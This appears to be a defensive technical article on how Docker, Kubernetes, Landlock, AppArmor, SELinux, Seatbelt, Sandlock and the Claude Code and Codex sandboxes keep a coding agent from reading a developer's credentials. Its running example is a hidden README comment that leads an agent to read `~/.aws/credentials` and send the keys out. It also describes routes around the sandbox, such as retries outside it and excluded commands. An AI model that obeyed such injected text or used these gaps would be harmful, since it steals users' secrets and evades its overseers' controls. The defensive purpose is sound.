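**Hidden `/proc` paths.** Some files in `/proc` and `/sys` describe the whole machine rather than one container. `/proc/kcore`, for example, gives access to the kernel's memory, which may still hold the contents of recently read files. Docker hides some of these paths by mounting empty files and directories over them, the same technique used to hide `~/.aws`, and makes others read-only.

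Docker's default seccomp profile blocks around 40 to 50 of roughly 340 system calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). The profile reduces the kernel's attack surface but, like other seccomp filters, can't protect particular files.

Docker's `--privileged` option removes the seccomp filter, the limits on capabilities and the restrictions on access to the host's devices. Developers sometimes turn it on for something as small as mounting a fresh `/proc` for a second sandbox inside the container. The sandbox author at shayon.dev considers the result arguably weaker than an ordinary container. It protects Ana's keys much less, because a privileged container can read the host's disk directly, even if she shared no directories. Developers can avoid this by granting only the capability the task requires or by using a user namespace.

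### A Kubernetes policy for an agent

Companies that run many containers usually manage them with Kubernetes, which distributes them over a group of machines called a cluster. The basic unit in Kubernetes is the pod, which is one or more containers that run together. A text file called a manifest describes each pod's settings. Kubernetes also uses the word "namespace" for a named group of objects in the cluster, which is unrelated to the kernel feature.

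*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a hardened manifest for a pod that runs agent-written code. The design assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely. The paper reports no measurements of how well the manifest withstands attacks, but each setting's effect on file reads follows from how it works.

| Setting | What it does | Effect on what the agent can read |
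|---|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName: gvisor` | puts a second kernel, gVisor, between the code and the host's kernel | None inside the pod. It makes the host's files harder to reach through a kernel flaw. |
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | leaves out a login token that Kubernetes otherwise adds | It removes a secret. |
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | refuses to start the container as root | Files that only root may read stay closed. |
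| `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` | applies the container runtime's standard filter | None |
| an image named by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents | ensures that the same image runs every time | It fixes which files come with the image, including any secret someone left there. |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | sets `no_new_privs` | Programs such as `sudo` can't be used to read root's files. |
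| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | makes the image's file tree read-only | None |
| `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` | removes every capability | No process can ignore permission bits. |
| limits of one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage | caps resource use | None |
| an `emptyDir` volume at `/workspace` | provides an empty, writable directory | It adds no existing files to the pod. |

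Like `--ro-bind / /` on Ana's laptop, `readOnlyRootFilesystem` stops the agent from changing the system's files but lets it read them all, so it doesn't protect secrets. A pod's files come from its image and the volumes that its manifest mounts, and a reviewer who wants to know what an agent can read should start with those.

One line in a manifest can undo this protection by adding a `hostPath` volume, which mounts a directory from the host machine along with any credentials in it. Podala Narasimha therefore applies Kubernetes' "restricted" Pod Security Standard to every pod in the group. The standard rejects pods configured with `hostPath` volumes, privileged mode or the host's namespaces. This protects against later edits to the manifest, including those made by an agent with permission to create pods.

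The service account token deserves the most attention because Kubernetes, by default, mounts it as a file under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io` in each container. Pods use it to log in to the Kubernetes API, the service that controls the cluster. If Ana's company runs her agent in such a pod, the hidden comment's request for `~/.aws/credentials` fails because her home directory isn't there, but an attacker who knows about Kubernetes would ask for the token instead. Code in the pod can read it with `cat`, and whoever has it can do anything the account is allowed to do. If that includes reading the cluster's stored secrets, the attacker may still obtain Amazon keys, perhaps including those of everyone else who uses the cluster.

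A pod that only runs tests can do without the automatic mount, because tests rarely need to control the cluster. For pods that need a token, Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived ones that only the intended service will accept, attached to accounts with few permissions. He also has a monitoring tool kill any process in the sandbox that opens the token's directory. The same rule covers a second directory, which holds the tokens that pods on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes use to obtain AWS credentials.

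Ana's project still has to get into the pod's empty workspace. If a setup step downloads a private repository using an address that contains a password, Git saves that address in the project's `.git/config`, where the agent can read it. The setup step should run elsewhere and copy in only the project's files, without the `.git` directory.

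## Landlock and other kernel rules on which files may be opened

A mount namespace hides Ana's keys by leaving them out of the file tree. With Landlock, the tree stays the same, but the kernel checks each file a process tries to open and refuses if it is outside the directories the process may use. Any program can restrict itself this way without being root or creating a user namespace, so Landlock avoids the dispute over whether ordinary users should have user namespaces.

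### Building a ruleset

Suppose Ana's agent program starts a child process for the shell. Before the shell runs, the child restricts itself by following the steps Salaün gives in the kernel's Landlock documentation.

1. The process asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports.
2. It creates a ruleset and lists the rights that the ruleset handles, such as reading, writing and executing files. Landlock will refuse a handled right everywhere unless a rule grants it, and it ignores any right that isn't on the list.
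3. It adds a rule for each directory the commands will need. To do this, it opens the directory and passes the kernel the file descriptor, along with the rights to grant there. The rule covers everything below that directory.
4. It sets `no_new_privs`, the flag that seccomp also requires.
5. It calls `landlock_restrict_self`, and the limits take effect.

The process can't lift the limits afterwards, and every process it starts inherits them. It can repeat the steps to add more layers, up to 16 in total. An access is allowed only if every layer and the ordinary permission bits allow it. A test runner with its own Landlock sandbox can therefore tighten the agent's limits but can't loosen them.

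For Ana's session, the ruleset handles every filesystem right and contains two rules:

```
/usr                  execute files, read files, list directories
/home/ana/code/app    read files, list directories, write, truncate,
                      create, delete, move and link
```

Neither rule mentions `~/.aws`, because Landlock blocks access to everything else in her home directory. A real session would need a few more rules, such as those for `/dev/null`, a temporary directory and some files in `/etc`.

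If only the child process restricts itself, the agent program's built-in file tools can still open the keys. The agent program can instead restrict itself when it starts, but the ruleset must then allow access to its settings and login token, so the agent's commands can read them too.

### How the kernel refuses to open the keys

The model follows the hidden comment and runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`. The kernel starts `/usr/bin/cat` because the rule for `/usr` grants execution. `cat` then calls `openat`. The kernel finds the file and checks its permission bits, which allow the read because the process runs as Ana.

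Landlock then looks for a rule on the file and on each directory above it, from `.aws` through `ana` and `home` to the root. It finds none, so `openat` fails with "Permission denied". For the project's README, Landlock finds the workspace rule one directory up and lets the file open.

A Landlock rule applies to a directory itself, whatever its name. Salaün's *Landlock LSM* (2026) explains that all access rights are tied to inodes, the kernel's records of files and directories. Landlock therefore doesn't compare path strings, so neither `..` nor a neighboring directory called `app-old` can cause a false match. It also checks the same file the kernel is about to open, so another thread can't swap the path between the check and the use.

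| Action in the sandbox | Result |
|---|---|
| Run `python3 fix.py` in the workspace | It works. |
| Run `./fix.py` directly | Permission denied, because no rule grants execution in the workspace |
| Run `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | Permission denied |
| Open a symbolic link in the workspace that points to the keys | Permission denied, because Landlock checks the file that the link leads to |
| Open a hard link to the keys that was already in the workspace | It prints the keys. |
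| Create a new hard link to the keys in the workspace | It fails. |
| List the contents of `~/.aws` | Permission denied |
| Look up the size and date of `~/.aws/credentials` | It works. |

An existing hard link in the workspace exposes the keys because Landlock checks the parent directories of the path that the process used to open the file. A command can't create such a link itself, because Landlock blocks linking or moving a file into a directory where the process would gain rights to it.

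### Why one file in an allowed directory is hard to exclude

Landlock's rules can only grant access. Suppose Ana's tools need many files from her home directory, so she wants to allow all of it except `~/.aws`. If she grants reading on `/home/ana`, Landlock also allows reads of the credentials file in `~/.aws`, because it checks the file's parent directories for rules that grant access. Adding a rule for `~/.aws` with fewer rights changes nothing, because one rule that grants the access is enough within a layer. A second layer doesn't help much either, since it would also have to list everything except `~/.aws`.

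She can leave out the rule for `/home/ana` and add one for each directory she wants to allow, such as `~/.config` and `~/Documents`. Salaün recommends granting rights as far down the tree as possible anyway. But the list won't include directories she creates later, and she can't let the agent list her home directory without also letting it list the file names in `~/.aws`.

A rule for a single file also stops applying if a program saves the file by renaming a new copy over it, because the new copy has a different inode. The agent then loses access until someone restarts it with a new ruleset. This is inconvenient but safer than hiding a secret file by mounting over it, because the same kind of save removes the mount and exposes the secret.

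The problem is worse inside the workspace, where the agent needs broad access. If `~/code/app` contains a `.env` file with passwords, the rule for the workspace also grants access to that file. Ana can move the passwords out of the project, or mount an empty file over `.env` before the agent starts.

A sandbox program can accept a list of forbidden paths and work out the permitted ones itself. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, reports that his tool Landstrip uses Landlock rules to implement all of Anthropic's sandbox policy for files. That policy includes blocked reads, so Landlock's need for a list of permitted paths is mostly an inconvenience for whoever writes the sandbox.

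Allowing only grants also has an advantage, because a ruleset that never mentions the keys refuses all their names outside the permitted directories.

### What Landlock leaves uncovered

Like a seccomp filter or a new file tree, Landlock doesn't block reads through file descriptors that a process already holds. An unrestricted program can also open the credentials file and pass the descriptor to a sandboxed process, which can then read it. A descriptor that a sandboxed process opens keeps its Landlock limits even if an unrestricted program receives it, so the agent can't get around a limit on truncating a file, for example, by passing the descriptor to a more privileged program.

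Landlock currently can't restrict `stat`, which returns a file's size, owner and dates. The agent can't read Ana's Amazon credentials file, but it can still find out that the file exists and when she last changed it.

Landlock can't restrict `chmod` either, which may be more serious. The agent runs as Ana, who owns the credentials file, so it can change the file's permission bits to let other accounts read it. The agent still couldn't open the file, but a service running under another account might then be able to read it on the agent's behalf.

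Landlock's file rules don't cover pipes, sockets and other objects that can be reached through Linux's `/proc` directory but don't belong to any visible filesystem. A separate restriction covers much of this gap. A process under Landlock can't debug processes outside its sandbox, and the kernel requires permission to debug a process before it gives access to that process's sensitive files in `/proc`. This also prevents the agent from reading secrets in the environment variables of Ana's other programs, though it can still read those in its own.

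Container programs often build a container's file tree with OverlayFS, which merges several directories into one. Landlock treats the merged tree and the original directories as separate sets of files, so a rule for one doesn't apply to the other. A bind mount contains the same files as the original directory, so rules on the original still apply.

A process with Landlock file rules can't mount anything or call `pivot_root`, so it can't escape the rules by rearranging the file tree. This also prevents bubblewrap from building a file tree inside such a sandbox, so a program that uses both has to start bubblewrap before applying Landlock.

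Ana may also want to know when the agent tries to open her keys. Landlock has written refusals to the system's audit log since Linux 6.15, according to *Landlock news #5*, the project's newsletter. By default, it logs them only until the process that set the limits starts a different program. If the agent's child process restricts itself and then starts the shell, Landlock won't log that `cat` was refused access to the keys unless the child set an extra flag.

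### Versions, and weaker protection on older kernels

Landlock's developers have added restrictions gradually. A program can tell which ones a kernel supports from the kernel's Landlock ABI version, a number that increases with each change to the interface.

| ABI version | Linux release | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories |
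| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and Unix domain sockets without a path |
| 7 | 6.15 | Settings for the audit log |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Unix domain sockets with a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same call |
| 12 | probably 7.4 | Linux capabilities and namespaces |

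The first version of Landlock could block a program from opening Ana's keys. Most later additions block indirect routes. For instance, the socket rules in Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) let a sandbox allow one service's socket and block the others. Seccomp can't make this distinction, so Claude Code's seccomp filter also blocks the helper that signs commits.

Version 12 appears in the documentation of October 2026. Linux 7.4 was still in testing in November, with a stable release expected around December 20, according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026). The stable kernel maintainer plans to make 7.3 the next long-term release, so version 12 will probably not reach many servers for some time.

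#### Rules for capabilities and namespaces

Many a kernel exploit creates a user namespace to gain capabilities, then creates a second namespace, such as a network namespace, where it can use those capabilities to reach vulnerable code. In *Landlock: Namespace and capability control* (July 2026), Salaün proposed restricting each part of this pattern separately, by limiting which types of namespace a process may create or join and which capabilities it may use, however it got them.

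A sandbox can restrict namespaces, capabilities, or both. If it restricts both, a process needs permission for network namespaces and for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to create a network namespace. Creating a user namespace requires no capability, so only the namespace rule can block it. The kernel refuses any namespace type or capability that the rules don't list, including those that future kernels add.

Ana's agent program could therefore block user namespaces for the agent's commands while leaving them on for her browser. Seccomp can do this only by blocking `clone3` entirely. Salaün cites the Dirty Frag exploit of May 2026 as one reason for the change, but one of the exploit's two flaws could reportedly be used without a namespace, so the new rules wouldn't have fully stopped it.

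#### Programs that continue without protection

Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach for programs that run on many kernels. The program checks the ABI version, drops the restrictions that the kernel doesn't support and applies the rest. If Landlock is unavailable, the documentation's sample code prints a message and continues without it.

This is reasonable for, say, a document viewer that restricts itself in case a malicious file exploits one of its bugs, because partial protection is better than the alternative of no limits. But an agent's sandbox may be the only reason Ana lets commands run without her approval. Some kernels include Landlock but don't turn it on at startup. On such a machine, a program that follows the sample code leaves her keys readable, and she may not notice the message.

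Partial protection can mislead her too. On a kernel with ABI version 3, Landlock protects her files but drops the rules on TCP ports, and nothing else in the ruleset will stop the agent from sending out the contents of the project.

Before version 8, `landlock_restrict_self` restricted only the thread that called it and anything that thread started later. If an agent program already had several threads, the others could still open the keys. Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (2026) added an option to restrict every thread at once. On older kernels, which lack this option, a program has to restrict itself before it starts other threads.

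The safer choice is for the agent to refuse to start below a minimum version. It can also test the sandbox by trying to open a harmless file outside the permitted directories, and stop if the file opens.

### AppArmor, SELinux and Seatbelt

Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025) quotes a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans that defines sandboxing as the ability to restrict a process's privileges from a program's own code, without administrator rights. Landlock fits this definition, as does Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox. AppArmor and SELinux, which are older Linux systems, instead have an administrator set the policy.

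| Mechanism | Who sets the policy | What the rules refer to | Can it limit reads? | How to exclude one file in an allowed directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Any program, for itself and its children | Files and directories, by inode | Yes | Grant access to everything else in the directory |
| AppArmor | The administrator | Paths | Yes | Add a deny rule |
| SELinux | The administrator | Labels on processes and files | Yes | Give the file a different label |
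| Seatbelt | Any program, for itself and its children | Paths | Yes | Add a deny rule |

#### AppArmor

AppArmor usually chooses a program's profile by the program's path. An administrator could write a profile for Ana's agent program that allows reading in her home directory but denies it in `~/.aws`. A deny rule overrides any rule that allows the same access, so this policy is much easier to write in AppArmor than in Landlock.

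The profile also specifies what happens when the agent starts another program, such as `cat`. The new program can keep the same profile, switch to its own or run without restrictions. If the administrator lets the shell run without restrictions, the rule about `~/.aws` no longer protects the keys from the agent's commands.

AppArmor applies its rules after the kernel has followed any symbolic links, so a symbolic link in the workspace doesn't get around the deny rule. An existing hard link to a denied file can still be used to open it, because the hard link's own path is in the workspace.

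#### SELinux

SELinux gives every process and every file a label. Its policy lists what processes with a given label may do to files with a given label, and SELinux denies everything else. The filesystem stores a file's label with its inode, so every hard link to the keys has the same label. If the policy doesn't let the agent's processes read files with that label, they can't read the keys through a hard link in the workspace. But a copy is a new file, and it normally gets a label based on the directory it is in.

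SELinux also checks files that are already open when a process switches to a new label or receives a descriptor from another process, a case that Landlock does not cover. But SELinux policies are hard to write, and most administrators use the one that comes with their distribution.

Enabling AppArmor or SELinux is not enough to protect Ana's keys. Ubuntu enables AppArmor by default, but a program without a profile can still read any file its user can. Fedora enables SELinux by default, but its standard policy puts almost no limits on programs that a user starts from a terminal.

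Fedora restricts containers much more strictly. It gives their processes a label that stops them from reading ordinary files in a home directory, even if Ana shares the directory with the container. Developers who run into this often tell the container program to relabel the shared directory. If Ana did that for her whole home directory, the container could read her keys.

#### Seatbelt

On a Mac, a program can apply a Seatbelt profile to itself, or a user can start a program under one with `sandbox-exec`. Child processes inherit the profile and can't remove it. A profile can allow reading everywhere except in one directory, such as `/Users/ana/.aws`. Seatbelt treats reading a file's contents and reading its metadata as separate operations, so a profile can also hide a file's size and dates, which Landlock leaves visible.

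Several coding agents use Seatbelt on Macs because it doesn't require administrator access and supports exceptions. But Apple has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated for years, and it doesn't fully document the profile language, so developers have to learn much of it from Apple's profiles and by experimenting. A macOS update could also change how a rule works.

On Linux, an administrator's AppArmor or SELinux policy can apply together with the limits a program sets on itself through Landlock. The kernel checks both and refuses access if either denies it. For example, an AppArmor profile could deny access to `~/.aws` on every company laptop, while each agent program uses Landlock to limit its commands to the current project.

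### Sandlock, a combination of Landlock and seccomp

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock runs an agent's commands without root, containers or mandatory namespaces. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock as open source. Its design principle is to enforce each rule at the earliest point where the decision can be made safely.

Sandlock can set some rules before a command starts, such as which directories the command may read. Landlock enforces the rules on files, TCP ports and communication between processes, and a seccomp filter refuses system calls that the command should never make. The kernel applies these rules without help from another program. Other decisions depend on what the command does later, such as which internet address it connects to. In those cases, seccomp suspends the system call and refers it to a supervisor process. If Sandlock can't make a decision without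 a race condition, it refuses the call.

When the agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials` under Sandlock, Landlock blocks the read, because Sandlock denies access to everything in the home directory that Ana hasn't permitted. The supervisor isn't involved in this check, so a bug in its path handling couldn't expose the keys. Sandlock requires at least Landlock ABI version 6 and won't start on an older kernel.

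The supervisor can also tighten the limits while a command runs. For example, installing packages requires network access but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't, so the supervisor can cut off the network when it detects that the test runner has started.

Sandlock can also split a job into stages that are connected by pipes and have different permissions. In one example, the first stage can read a private data file, but the second, which converts the text to capitals, can't. An agent could use this to keep the stage that reads strangers' text off the network. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock doesn't control what goes through the pipe, so a hijacked first stage can still send misleading text to the second.

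#### Startup time and throughput

Agents run many short commands, so the time it takes to start a sandbox matters. Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time to run `echo`, a program that prints its arguments. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in the same test. They also give approximate startup times for other tools.

| Tool | Approximate startup time |
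|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, which runs microVMs | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | 300 ms |

An agent that runs 50 commands would spend a total of about a third of a second starting Sandlock, compared with 15 seconds if it started a new Docker container for each command. Ana could keep one container open for the whole session, so this comparison matters most if each command needs its own permissions.

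Wang and Zheng also measured Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. With Sandlock, it handled about 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76 percent of its unsandboxed speed.

The Redis test used Sandlock's fixed rules, so it mainly shows that Landlock and a seccomp filter add very little overhead. The supervisor is slower, and when it had to handle each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Delays from the supervisor could matter more in Sandlock's copy-on-write mode, which captures a command's changes to files so that the user can discard them. By default, this mode sends every attempt to open a file through the supervisor, and a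 large build may open many thousands of files.

#### What Sandlock excludes

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's enforcement with ten checks, including attempts to read files outside the permitted directories and connect to forbidden hosts. Sandlock passed all ten. The basic rules therefore work, but the checks are too few and too simple to show how well Sandlock would withstand a determined attacker.

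Sandlock assumes that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent program are trustworthy. It does not aim to defend against kernel flaws, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources, or side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, such as through small differences in timing. Its memory limits depend on the supervisor counting requests, which is enough to stop a buggy program but weaker than cgroups against a hostile one. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM instead for services that run hostile code from many customers on shared machines.

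## What coding agents let commands read by default

Sandlock keeps commands out of Ana's home directory unless she permits a path. Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes from similar kernel features, but their default policies let commands read nearly every file she can read, including `~/.aws/credentials`. Both products restrict writing files and using the network much more tightly.

### The default policies

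These defaults apply to commands on the user's own machine. The Claude Code column assumes that Ana has turned its sandbox on.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Mechanism on Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
| Mechanism on Windows | None, except in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows | Its own Windows sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 |
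| Commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | The whole disk |
| Commands can write to | The workspace, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | The workspace and temporary directories |
| Network | Blocked until the user approves a domain | Off |

Anthropic ships Claude Code with the sandbox off, and users turn it on with `/sandbox`. Until then, shell commands run with all of Ana's access, and only permission rules limit them. By default, those rules let `cat` and other commands that Anthropic classes as read-only run without a prompt, so the model can get the keys without Ana's approval.

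Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't stop that read. In June 2026, Anthropic listed `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` among the paths sandboxed commands can still read by default, and in its November settings reference it wrote that they can read "the rest of the filesystem, including credential files". Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so Ana has to list her own.

The sandbox does hinder the next step of the theft, which is sending the keys out. A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays its traffic. If the command tries to send the keys to an unfamiliar domain, Claude Code normally asks Ana first.

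Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. For version-controlled projects, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the `workspace-write` mode, in which the agent can edit the project and run commands there without asking. For other folders, it recommends `read-only`, in which the agent needs approval for edits and commands.

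Both products also block changes to some files in the workspace. Codex makes `.git` and its own settings directory read-only, and Claude Code blocks writes to its settings files and to Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Without this protection, a sandboxed command could write instructions for a program outside the sandbox to run later.

### What Codex's built-in profiles let commands read

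Codex is replacing its older sandbox modes with permission profiles, which are still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. `:read-only` prevents changes, `:workspace` allows them in the workspace and temporary directories, and `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's restrictions. These descriptions cover writing but leave the limits on reading unclear.

OpenAI's example configurations show that `:workspace` lets commands read the whole disk by default. To restrict reading to the project, OpenAI extends `:workspace` with the line `":root" = "deny"`, and a comment there explains that the line denies read access to all files on disk. The line would be unnecessary if `:workspace` already blocked those reads. Examples that start from an empty profile don't need it, because an empty profile keeps file access restricted. The older `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes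 also let commands read the whole disk.

Codex has an optional reviewer, a second agent that checks requests for signs of data theft or searches for credentials. It reviews only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Under the default policy, the sandbox allows `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, so the reviewer never examines that command. The reviewer may still catch an attempt to send the keys if sending them requires approval.

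### The case for open reads and the objection to it

The practical argument for this default is that development tools keep files in many places. Even OpenAI's workspace-only profile has to allow access to the directories that hold common programs. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* describes a setup that blocks the home directory, then makes exceptions for Git's settings, the Ruby and Node version managers, the list of known SSH servers and several other paths.

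Some legitimate commands need secrets. If Ana blocks `~/.ssh`, Git may be unable to reach a private repository with her key, and Amazon's command-line tools can't log in without credentials. A sandbox that breaks a project on its first run also gives people a reason to turn it off.

The security argument is that an attacker gains nothing by reading a file that can't be sent off the machine. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. Under the default read policy, that protection depends almost entirely on the network restrictions, because commands can read the keys.

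Reehals (2026), in the developer's guide *Claude Code sandbox*, objects to this arrangement because a process that can read credentials and reach the network "does not need write access to ruin your day". He cites a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team, in which an ordinary-looking project led a coding agent to download and run a program that gave the attacker remote control with the developer's access. The project contained no malicious program for a reviewer to find. The team reported that versions of the attack worked against Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

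Developers also have the most reason to relax the network restriction, because many projects have to download packages. A Codex configuration in the UT Austin lecture turns network access on and includes a note that installations fail without it. In Codex's older settings, turning on network access lets commands make any outbound connection unless the user also enables a separate filtering feature. With those settings and the default read policy, Ana's agent could read her keys and send them anywhere without asking her, because neither step requires leaving the sandbox.

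Claude Code has a similar weakness in `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips approval prompts. In this mode, sandboxed commands can connect to domains outside the allowed list unless the user has denied those domains or made the list strict. Under the default policy, a command could then both read Ana's files and send them out, though she might reasonably expect the sandbox to matter most when she has turned off the prompts.

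Even if the sandbox blocks all of a command's network access, the keys can still leave her laptop. The command can print them, and its output goes to the model's provider. As Anthropic notes, isolation doesn't change what the provider receives. The model could also try to pass the keys to a web-fetching tool, which the command sandbox doesn't restrict.

Letting commands read system programs and shared libraries by default makes sense, but there is much less reason to let them read `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`. Most commands in a coding session need neither, and a user could allow access for the few that do. Blocking well-known credential files by default would break some workflows, but it would also protect people who never open the sandbox settings.

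### What the 84 percent figure measures

In October 2025, Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer permission prompts in its own internal use.

In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Some commands are exceptions, including those that match an explicit "ask" rule. Users can also keep the ordinary prompts, and the file and network limits are the same either way.

The figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer interruptions can also mean fewer checks before a command reads files. Without auto-allow, Claude Code might ask Ana before running a new Python script. With auto-allow, the script runs immediately, and the default policy still lets it open her keys, although the sandbox restricts its network access.

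That is probably a good tradeoff, since people approve most prompts and can't easily tell what a script will read. It would be better if the sandbox also blocked reads of the credentials file.

### What Claude Code's command sandbox leaves uncovered

The sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. It does not cover several other parts of a session, and some commands can run outside it.

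| Gap | Consequence for Ana's keys | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | The Read tool can open the keys even if the sandbox's `denyRead` setting blocks them. | Add a permission rule against reading `~/.aws`. |
| Inherited environment variables | Commands can print any keys in the variables they inherit. | Remove those variables with `sandbox.credentials`. |
| Excluded commands | A command on the exclusion list runs with Ana's full access and an open network. | Exclude as few commands as possible. |
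| Commands retried outside | A command that failed in the sandbox may run again with full access. | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. |
| A missing dependency | Every command may run without a sandbox. | Set `failIfUnavailable` to `true`. |
| Hooks and local tool servers | These programs run with Ana's full access. | Put the whole Claude Code process in an outer sandbox. |

#### Commands that leave the sandbox

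Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox because some tools don't work inside it. The user normally has to approve the retry, but Anthropic warns that if an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt.

Suppose Ana has told Claude Code never to ask before running her test command. The edited test reads the keys inside the sandbox, but the network restriction stops it from sending them. Claude then requests a retry outside the sandbox, the saved rule approves it, and the same test runs with an open network. Blocking the credentials file wouldn't help, because the retry also runs without the file restrictions. Turning off retries outside the sandbox prevents the test from sending the keys this way.

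Excluded commands are risky for a similar reason. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers often exclude it. Docker Compose, which starts a group of containers, takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. An excluded Compose command can then give a container access to directories outside the workspace. Excluded commands still go through the permission rules, but a broad "allow" rule can approve them without a prompt.

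A project can also supply its own exclusions through a settings file in the repository. Ana's attacker is a contributor, so a change to that file may reach her along with the altered README. If administrators require the sandbox through centrally managed settings, Claude Code ignores repository settings that loosen it. In version 2.1.285 or later, Ana can get the same protection for a session by turning retries off with the `--settings` option when she starts Claude Code.

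#### When the sandbox doesn't start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two programs, bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, commands run unsandboxed unless Ana has set `failIfUnavailable`.

Codex warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing or if its bundled substitute can't create a user namespace. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the selected policy. For systems where AppArmor blocks the namespace, OpenAI suggests turning off the restriction for the whole machine. Anthropic instead provides an AppArmor profile that exempts only bubblewrap, which is safer because other programs remain restricted.

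#### An outer sandbox

Anthropic's separate sandbox package can cover these gaps by restricting the whole Claude Code process. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended work. A container or virtual machine can also enclose the whole process, as a virtual machine does for Claude Cowork.

If Ana uses the package, she should check that her policy has loaded. If the usual settings file doesn't exist, the package still starts, with built-in defaults that block the network and most writes, so she can't tell from a successful start whether it is blocking reads of her home directory.

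### A Claude Code configuration that protects the home directory

Ana can save this configuration as `.claude/settings.json` in her project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        { "mode": "deny", "name": "AWS_SESSION_TOKEN" },
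        { "mode": "deny", "name": "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY" },
        { "mode": "deny", "name": "AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `enabled` | Turns on the command sandbox. |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Stops Claude Code from starting without the sandbox. |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | Prevents retries outside the sandbox. |
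| `denyRead` | Blocks commands from reading the home directory and the project's `.env` file, which may hold passwords. |
| `allowRead` | Readmits the project, which lies inside the home directory. |
| The three `envVars` entries | Remove Ana's Amazon keys and session token from the environment of sandboxed commands. |
| `permissions.deny` | Stops the built-in file tools from opening the Amazon credentials or the `.env` file. |

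When two read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies. Commands can therefore read the project even though the home directory is blocked, but they can't read the project's `.env` file, which has its own block. If the tests need `.env`, Ana can give them a version with harmless test passwords.

The meaning of the dot in `allowRead` depends on which settings file it is in. In project settings, it means the project's root, but in Ana's personal settings it means `~/.claude`. The configuration from makandra uses the dot in a personal settings file, where, according to Anthropic, it would not make the project readable again. That configuration also excludes all Git commands from the sandbox, which is convenient, but the exclusion also covers other programs that Git starts.

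According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds the paths in the two permission rules to the sandbox's blocked reads, so the rules may look redundant for commands. Reehals, however, says that a permission rule has no effect on a sandboxed `cat`. Listing `.env` in both the permission rules and the sandbox's blocked reads avoids relying on either account. Ana can't replace the rules with one that denies her whole home directory, because Claude Code's permission rules don't let her readmit the project afterwards.

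Claude Code's file tools can still open other private files in Ana's home directory unless she adds rules to block them. A broader setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, limits the file tools too. It also stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, but they can still read the workspace. While the setting is on, a repository can't re-allow other paths, so it protects Ana better than path rules in a project file that contributors can edit.

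She should test the policy with a harmless file outside the project. If she used her real credentials and the policy failed, the test would send them to Anthropic. She also has to ask Claude to run the command that reads the file, because commands she types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

#### Letting tests use keys they can't read

Removing the keys would break tests that need to connect to Amazon. Claude Code can instead mask the keys by giving commands placeholders, which the network proxy replaces with the real values in requests to approved servers.

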